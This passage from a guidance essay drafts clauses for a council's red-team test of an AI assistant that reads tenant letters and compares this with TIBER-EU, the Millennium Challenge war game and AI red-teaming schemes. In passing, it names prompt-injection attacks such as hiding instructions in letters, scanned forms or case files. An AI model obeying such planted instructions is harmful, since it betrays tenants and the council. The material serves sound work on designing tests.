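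The legal argument explains why firms don't share their records with outsiders, but it is a poor reason to keep no records at all. It is also based on US law, so a council outside the US would need local legal advice.

### Clauses on the record

These clauses continue the council's draft.

24. **Findings.** For each finding, testers keep the configuration, their instructions, the full interaction, the expected and observed behaviour, every retry, the scores and the reasons for its severity.
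25. **Runs.** The test environment automatically records its version, network policy, reachable systems, safeguards and dates for every run, as measured and not as planned. The supplier keeps these records for three years. If anyone later finds a fault in the environment, the supplier tells the council within a week which runs it affected.
26. **Sessions.** Testers work in sessions of about ninety minutes, each with a charter of one or two sentences, and may leave the charter for anything that looks important. The test leader debriefs them the same day and keeps the original charter.
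27. **Hunches.** Before trying a new idea, the tester writes one line about it. "It felt worth trying" is a sufficient reason.
28. **Severity.** The judges named in clause 6 score each finding separately, with reasons, before they discuss it. None of them may judge a fault that they found. The report gives their original scores beside the final one.
29. **Pay.** The council pays testers for their time, and nobody ranks them by attempts, sessions or findings.
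30. **Access.** The council publishes a summary and the hash of the full log. A reviewer with no financial tie to the council or the supplier may read everything else except real tenants' data, and may publish her opinion of the test without revealing how to repeat an attack.
31. **Lawyers.** The test is ordinary council business. Both parties may take legal advice about the results, but they agree not to withhold the record from the reviewer. If the director leaves a serious fault unrepaired, her written reply explains why.

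## What testers are left free to do, and how existing schemes draw the line

Following TAIRC's proposal, none of the 31 clauses now in the council's draft requires the testers to try a particular attack. The rules fix the decision, the target, the authority, the safety boundary, the evidence standard and the escalation steps. The testers choose which attacks to try and in what order, and they adapt them to the assistant's responses.

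A rule about permission or time can also limit the testers' choice of methods, since it can rule out an attack as completely as a script can. If the council forbids its testers to phone the staff who review outgoing email, that is a rule about authority, but it also prevents them from finding out whether a clerk would approve a suspicious message after a call from someone posing as the supplier.

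### Limits that remove attacks

Organisers often have good reasons for such limits, and they can sometimes make up for what the limits remove.

| Limit | Why the council may want it | Attacks it removes | How to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribes or threats | It protects staff | Any attack that starts with a corrupt or frightened clerk | Give testers the access that such a clerk would have |
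| Ten days of testing | Testers are expensive, and the director has a deadline | Attacks that take weeks to prepare | Give testers information they would have gathered in that time |
| A threat model of untrained members of the public | Most letters come from them | Attacks by insiders and skilled criminals | Reserve some sessions for a stronger attacker |
| Access only by letter | Tenants reach the assistant this way | Attacks that start in the case files or the guidance it searches | Let testers plant text in an invented case file |

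A short deadline can hinder testing as much as a ban. If a team has a 5 per cent chance each day of finding a certain fault, it has about a 40 per cent chance of finding it in ten days (1 − 0.95^10) and about a 95 per cent chance in 60 days. These figures hold only if the daily chance stays the same. In practice, it rises as testers learn, falls as they run out of ideas, and is zero for some attacks until the preparation is finished.

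So the six elements partly limit the method, because they determine which attacks the testers can choose from. Unlike a script, they still let the council's testers try any number of letters that nobody at the council has imagined. A reader of the report can also see which kinds of attack the rules excluded. Some exclusions are unavoidable, since nobody should threaten a clerk to make a test more realistic.

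### Giving testers what a banned method would have won

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) covers tests in which hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems. It tells banks to ban certain methods in their contracts with testers, including blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. To make up for these bans and the limited time, the bank can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network or information about a target, but it has to log each one.

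Before the attack begins, the testers list the leg-ups they expect to need, with deadlines. The bank can then prepare them without alerting the staff who defend its systems.

The benefit of helping testers past a stage is easiest to see in an attack with several stages. Suppose testers trying to send a false payment have a 10 per cent chance of getting into a bank in the time available, and then a 50 per cent chance of reaching its payment system. Without help, they reach the payment system in only 5 per cent of tests, so the bank would rarely learn how well that system is protected. If the bank lets them in at the start, they reach it half the time.

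The report must then give the results for each stage separately. With the leg-up, the testers send a false payment in 40 per cent of tests, but their chance of completing the whole attack unaided is 4 per cent. A leg-up also can't show whether the banned method would have worked. Testers given a clerk's password learn what a bribed clerk could do, but not how many clerks would take a bribe.

The ECB reports from experience that banks gain more from a test when they give testers more relevant information, though it offers no figures. It sensibly requires that an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained the same information. Without that condition, a bank could hand over a password that no outsider would get, and it would learn little about its defences from the resulting break-in.

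### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US military ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, is the hardest case for any division between fixed rules and free methods. It combined live exercises with computer simulation, took two years to plan, involved 13,000 troops and cost $250 million. Congress had ordered it to explore the problems US forces would face in wars after 2010. A "Blue" force represented the United States. A "Red" force, commanded by the retired Marine Corps lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, represented a hostile faction in a fictional country on the Persian Gulf.

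In the simulation, Van Riper evaded Blue's electronic surveillance by sending orders by motorcycle messenger and launching aircraft with light signals instead of radio. When Blue sent an ultimatum with a 24-hour deadline, he took it as a warning. He used small boats to find the fleet and fired a large salvo of cruise missiles before Blue attacked. The missiles sank sixteen ships: an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five of the six amphibious ships. Small boats, some on suicide missions, then sank many more. A real attack on that scale would have killed more than 20,000 people.

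The organisers suspended the game, put the ships back in the water and changed the rules. They ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that Blue could destroy it, and forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft carrying Blue's paratroopers and marines. Van Riper said that officials also banned some of his weapons and tactics and made him reveal where some of his units were. He resigned partway through, and Blue won.

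General Peter Pace defended the restart, arguing that restoring Blue's forces after they were killed on the first day gave the military 13 more days of experiment instead of leaving those forces idle. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the game, said that Van Riper was free in some parts and constrained in others so that the organisers could carry out the experiment.

The first result also had weaknesses. The simulation delivered intelligence to Blue late, hampered its ships' close-range defences, and placed some ships unrealistically close to Red's weapons. Blue also had to avoid busy shipping lanes, which kept it near Red's shore, and civilian traffic restricted its automatic defences. A commander in a real peacetime crisis might well face those last two problems, but the simulation's faults gave Red an advantage that no real enemy would have.

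Pace's argument seems a good reason to refloat the ships. Refloating them resembles a leg-up, except that the defender received it. It does no harm as long as the first result stays in the report. The software faults were a reason to repair the simulation and let Red attack again. Even the ban on shooting at aircraft may have had a practical purpose, because real troops had come to practise the landings.

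But these arguments don't support the military's conclusion. The official report acknowledged that the organisers had restricted Red to the point where "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. A spokesman nevertheless said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts Blue had tested. A game with a guaranteed winner can show that troops are able to carry out a landing, but not that they would survive one under enemy fire.

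The military could have kept both parts by running a free contest first, letting its result stand, and calling the rest a rehearsal. Ordering Red to switch on the radar would have been harmless in a rehearsal, but in a test it took that choice away from Red without protecting anyone or making the outcome easier to interpret.

Mayer was also responsible for developing the concepts the game was supposed to test. He may have changed the rules for the reasons he gave, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether he did so for those reasons or because he wanted the concepts to succeed.

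### Tests of European banks

Under TIBER-EU, somebody outside the bank has to agree to such changes. A public authority appoints a test manager, and the bank appoints a control team, a small group of its staff who know about the test while the defenders do not. Both must approve the testers' plan, any later change to it, and every leg-up. If they can't agree on a crucial decision, either can take it to their superiors. The test manager can also refuse to recognise the test if, for example, someone has compromised its secrecy or quality.

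The TIBER-EU framework is voluntary, but EU law requires tests of this kind. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges significant financial institutions to undergo threat-led tests at least every three years. The ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for the institutions it oversees. A separate regulation, (EU) 2025/1190, sets out the detailed legal standards. The ECB's guide still leaves room to adapt each test, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow.

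Much of the test is fixed before an attack begins. The bank lists the critical functions in scope, usually no more than ten, and sets at least one "flag" for each system, which is an objective for the testers to reach. An outside company studies the bank's likely attackers and describes at least three threat scenarios. Together, these must cover threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. The testers' plan then lists allowed and forbidden techniques and the expected route for each scenario. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks.

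The ECB says that the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook". It wants the plan to offer several creative options for each phase, and it expects testers who meet an obstacle to find another way to the flag.

That expectation is in some tension with the rule that changes to the plan need approval. The two are presumably compatible if the plan describes routes broadly, so that testers can improvise with permitted techniques and need approval only for something new. A request needn't wait long, because testers report to the control team and test manager at least weekly, and the ECB strongly recommends daily contact. Approval is a reasonable precaution on a live payment system, where a mistake could stop people's wages. The council's sealed copy carries no such risk, so clause 10 lets testers try new attacks without asking.

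If the defenders in a TIBER-EU test discover the testers beyond doubt, the two sides may continue the test by working together for a while, which is called purple teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) treats this as a last resort. The control team must propose it, and the test manager must accept it. The bank still learns from the test, and the later findings are recorded as coming from cooperation instead of a secret attack.

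### Guidance for AI systems

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by contrast, requires some free exploration. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to including open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties.

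The Code lists red teaming as one of several possible methods and lets evaluators choose the attacks. It has no role like TIBER-EU's test manager for approving changes to an individual test.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes the process in much more detail, in 15 steps from management's decision to run a test to a check on whether the repairs worked. Testers study the system, write risk scenarios, turn those into attack scenarios and carry them out. They begin with individual prompts and then attack the system as a whole. They may work by hand or use automated tools and AI agents.

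Two features of the guide reduce the risk that a team will follow these steps mechanically, like a script. The scope should cover the entire system rather than a particular component or kind of attack, although large systems may need testing in parts. The person who plans the attacks must be independent of the manager in charge of development. The Japan AI Safety Institute still wants that manager closely involved, because the testers need information about the design and a place to work. It expects organisations to adapt the process to their own structure.

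*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI varied its rules with the purpose of the testing. To discover new risks, it often gave outside experts open-ended instructions and let them test as they chose. For more structured work, it could specify the subject, the threat model and how to present findings. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in its protection against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used the testers' prompts to build automated tests for some of those areas. This account is two years old, so it may not describe the company's current practice.

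The same paper shows how the choice of software can limit testers' methods. A chat window encourages testers to explore, a data-labelling tool steers them into particular tasks, and direct programming access lets them automate attacks. If the council gave its testers a web form with one box for a letter and another for a rating, it would discourage long exchanges with the assistant even without a rule against them.

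The research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, with its specifications for elite red teams, goes furthest in setting testers' working conditions. It focuses on model theft or sabotage by a powerful state, and warns that laboratories often create false confidence by giving teams too few resources or restricting what they may attack. It therefore recommends that the specifications state the investment in years of expert work as well as money, and make clear when testers may use malware, deceive staff or enter buildings.

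To simulate the strongest attackers, *AI Security Priorities* proposes starting testers with an insider's credentials, detailed knowledge of the system, and the network access an attacker could gain through an unknown software flaw. These detailed rules widen the search for weaknesses, because they prevent a laboratory from claiming that a small, hurried team represented a state attacker. The agenda also proposes ways to ensure that successive exercises use different attack strategies. It acknowledges that overly rigid requirements might lead some organisations to reject the specifications altogether.

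| Scheme | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB's TIBER-EU | Functions, flags, scenarios, banned acts, at least 12 weeks | The route to each flag, within the permitted techniques | Control team and test manager |
| EU Code of Practice | A commitment to evaluate serious risks, partly by open-ended testing | Particular methods and attacks | No named person for a single test |
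| Japan AI Safety Institute | A 15-step process, a whole-system scope, an independent attack planner | Attacks and tools | Management approves the launch, and organisations may adapt the steps |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Model version, interface, first priorities, format of findings | Nearly everything in exploratory work, less in structured work | OpenAI sets the terms, and testers help shape the areas to test |
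| *AI Security Priorities* | Skills, time, money, access and permitted tactics for each class of attacker | Particular attacks | The future specifications would have to settle this |

All five schemes leave testers some choice of attack, so TAIRC's division is fairly close to existing practice. They differ much more over who can change the rules. Only TIBER-EU gives an outsider a say in every change to the plan, and it can do so because a public authority already supervises the banks.

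### When the developer sets the terms

The council is testing a supplier's product and wants to find its faults, while the supplier hopes there are none, so each has a reason to check the other's proposals. But a developer that tests its own model can set the terms alone, including what outside testers may see, how long they have and what they may publish. It can use any of these terms to influence the result without prescribing which attacks testers try.

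Access is a good example because every version of a model has drawbacks as a target. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a version without safeguards helps reveal what a model can do but doesn't represent the product people will use. Findings may also be out of date once the developer adds protections. The public product is fully representative, but users already have it by the time testers examine it. A developer could therefore choose an early version in good faith and later dismiss the findings as obsolete.

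Publication terms affect what readers learn, even when the testing was excellent. If a developer can remove a finding, a short public report may mean that the testers found little or that the developer cut a lot. Outside testers may also hesitate to object to poor terms because they hope to be invited back. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

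There is a case for letting developers make some of these choices. Their staff see the first evaluation results and know which abilities to expect in a new model, so OpenAI had internal teams set the first priorities and then asked outside experts to refine or broaden them. Some details must also stay secret. These are reasons to consult developers, but they don't require giving them the final word. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red teaming needs thresholds and accountability practices specified from outside.

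Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, lists conditions that would compromise a red team's independence. His subject is a company's strategy for adopting AI, but several of the conditions fit a test of a model equally well:

- the team reports to the person whose plan it is examining;
- management can narrow the scope after commissioning the work;
- management can edit the findings before the board sees them;
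- the team can't report a refusal of access as a finding.

Janssen would let managers correct factual errors and give a separate response. He says nobody has yet validated this design, and he accepts that such rules reduce the risk of a captured red team but don't eliminate it.

The last condition is easy to meet and probably the most useful. A developer may have a good reason for refusing to show testers its filters, but readers who aren't told about the refusal may assume that the testers examined the filters and found nothing wrong.

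Companies that sell tests also have a reason to favour rules that require more testing. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, the company behind the misconfigured test networks at Anthropic and OpenAI, and two of them co-founded it. They disclose that several of the paper's recommendations, including specifications for elite red teams, could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND, the research organisation where several other contributors work, had independent reviewers check the paper with those interests in mind. The recommendations may still be right.

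### What embedded evaluators change

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, who work within a developer instead of receiving a model for a short test. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

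The main change so far is that the two companies have made public promises. An evaluator whom either company shuts out can now cite its promise, which makes a refusal more embarrassing. If the companies follow through, embedding evaluators should help most with access and time. An evaluator who is there every week can notice that the version under test differs from the one about to be released, and can return to an odd result a month later.

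But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle who selects and pays them, whether they may publish without permission, or what happens when the company turns down a request. An evaluator could have excellent access and still be unable to tell the public about a serious fault.

Nuclear inspection offers a stronger model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor site, according to *AI Security Priorities*. These inspectors work for the regulator, whereas an evaluator under a voluntary commitment is there with the developer's consent, which the developer could withdraw.

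Evaluators and company staff who share an office for a year may become reluctant to embarrass one another. The agenda recommends rotating the people who assess AI companies and separating their work from paid advice. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes an embedded evaluator useful, so staggering the changes and keeping one experienced person in place would help.

The commitments are too recent for anyone to tell whether they have changed any test's result. If an evaluator published that it had been refused access, that would be better evidence than another pledge, because it would show that an evaluator could report something unwelcome.

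### Clauses on freedom and changes

The council's draft needs a few more clauses to protect the testers' freedom and to control changes.

32. **Choice of attack.** Testers decide which attacks to try, in what order, and when to change or abandon one. Nobody may require or forbid an attack except to enforce the limits on permission, safety and stopping in clauses 9 to 23.
33. **Leg-ups.** If testers make no progress on one stage of an attack for two days, the test leader may give them access or information that a real attacker could plausibly obtain. She logs it, and the report says which stage the testers skipped.
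34. **Changes to the rules.** The director and the test leader must both agree to any change in writing, and give a reason. The supplier may comment. A change never cancels an earlier result, and the report separates findings from before and after it. If a change affects a system that somebody else controls, that owner must consent too.
35. **Refusals and edits.** If the council or the supplier refuses a request for access, time or information, the report records the refusal and the reason. Both may correct factual errors and attach a reply, but neither may remove or soften a finding.

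Clause 34 lets the director refuse a change that the testers need, which gives her some power to protect her own project. The independent reviewer in clause 30 can at least read the refusal. A council with more money could give the reviewer a vote, much as TIBER-EU gives one to the test manager.

### A test for any proposed rule

When someone proposes a new rule, the council can ask whether it protects someone or makes the result interpretable. A rule that does neither only limits which attacks testers can try, and the council should leave it out. Since people can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure, whoever proposes one should have to name the person it protects or the part of the report that would be unclear without it. If the rule meets this test, the council should still ask whether a different rule could serve the same purpose and exclude fewer attacks.

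The ban in clause 11 on contacting real tenants is easy to justify because it protects people who never agreed to a test. But it also rules out a realistic attack, in which a criminal persuades a tenant to forward a letter containing hidden instructions. The council can keep the ban and compensate by letting testers send the letter from an invented tenant's account. The testers can then report what the assistant did with the letter, but not how many real tenants would have forwarded it.

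Under clause 27, testers are asked to write one line about each new idea before they try it. These notes help readers tell a planned attack from a lucky accident, though they don't protect anyone. The clause doesn't rule out any attack, because a hunch is reason enough to try one. If the test leader had to approve each line, the leader would start choosing the attacks, and the record would be hardly any clearer.

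Suppose the supplier proposes a clause that lets testers hide instructions only in typed letters, because scanned forms take a long time to process and could disrupt the service. The council should reject the clause, since the test runs on a sealed copy and no tenant would wait any longer. If the supplier is worried about the cost of computing, a limit on pages per hour would control it while still letting testers hide instructions in scanned forms. The supplier might answer that the assistant will not accept scanned forms during the pilot. That would be a fact about the target, which belongs in clause 4, and the supplier would then have to block scanned forms in the pilot as well.
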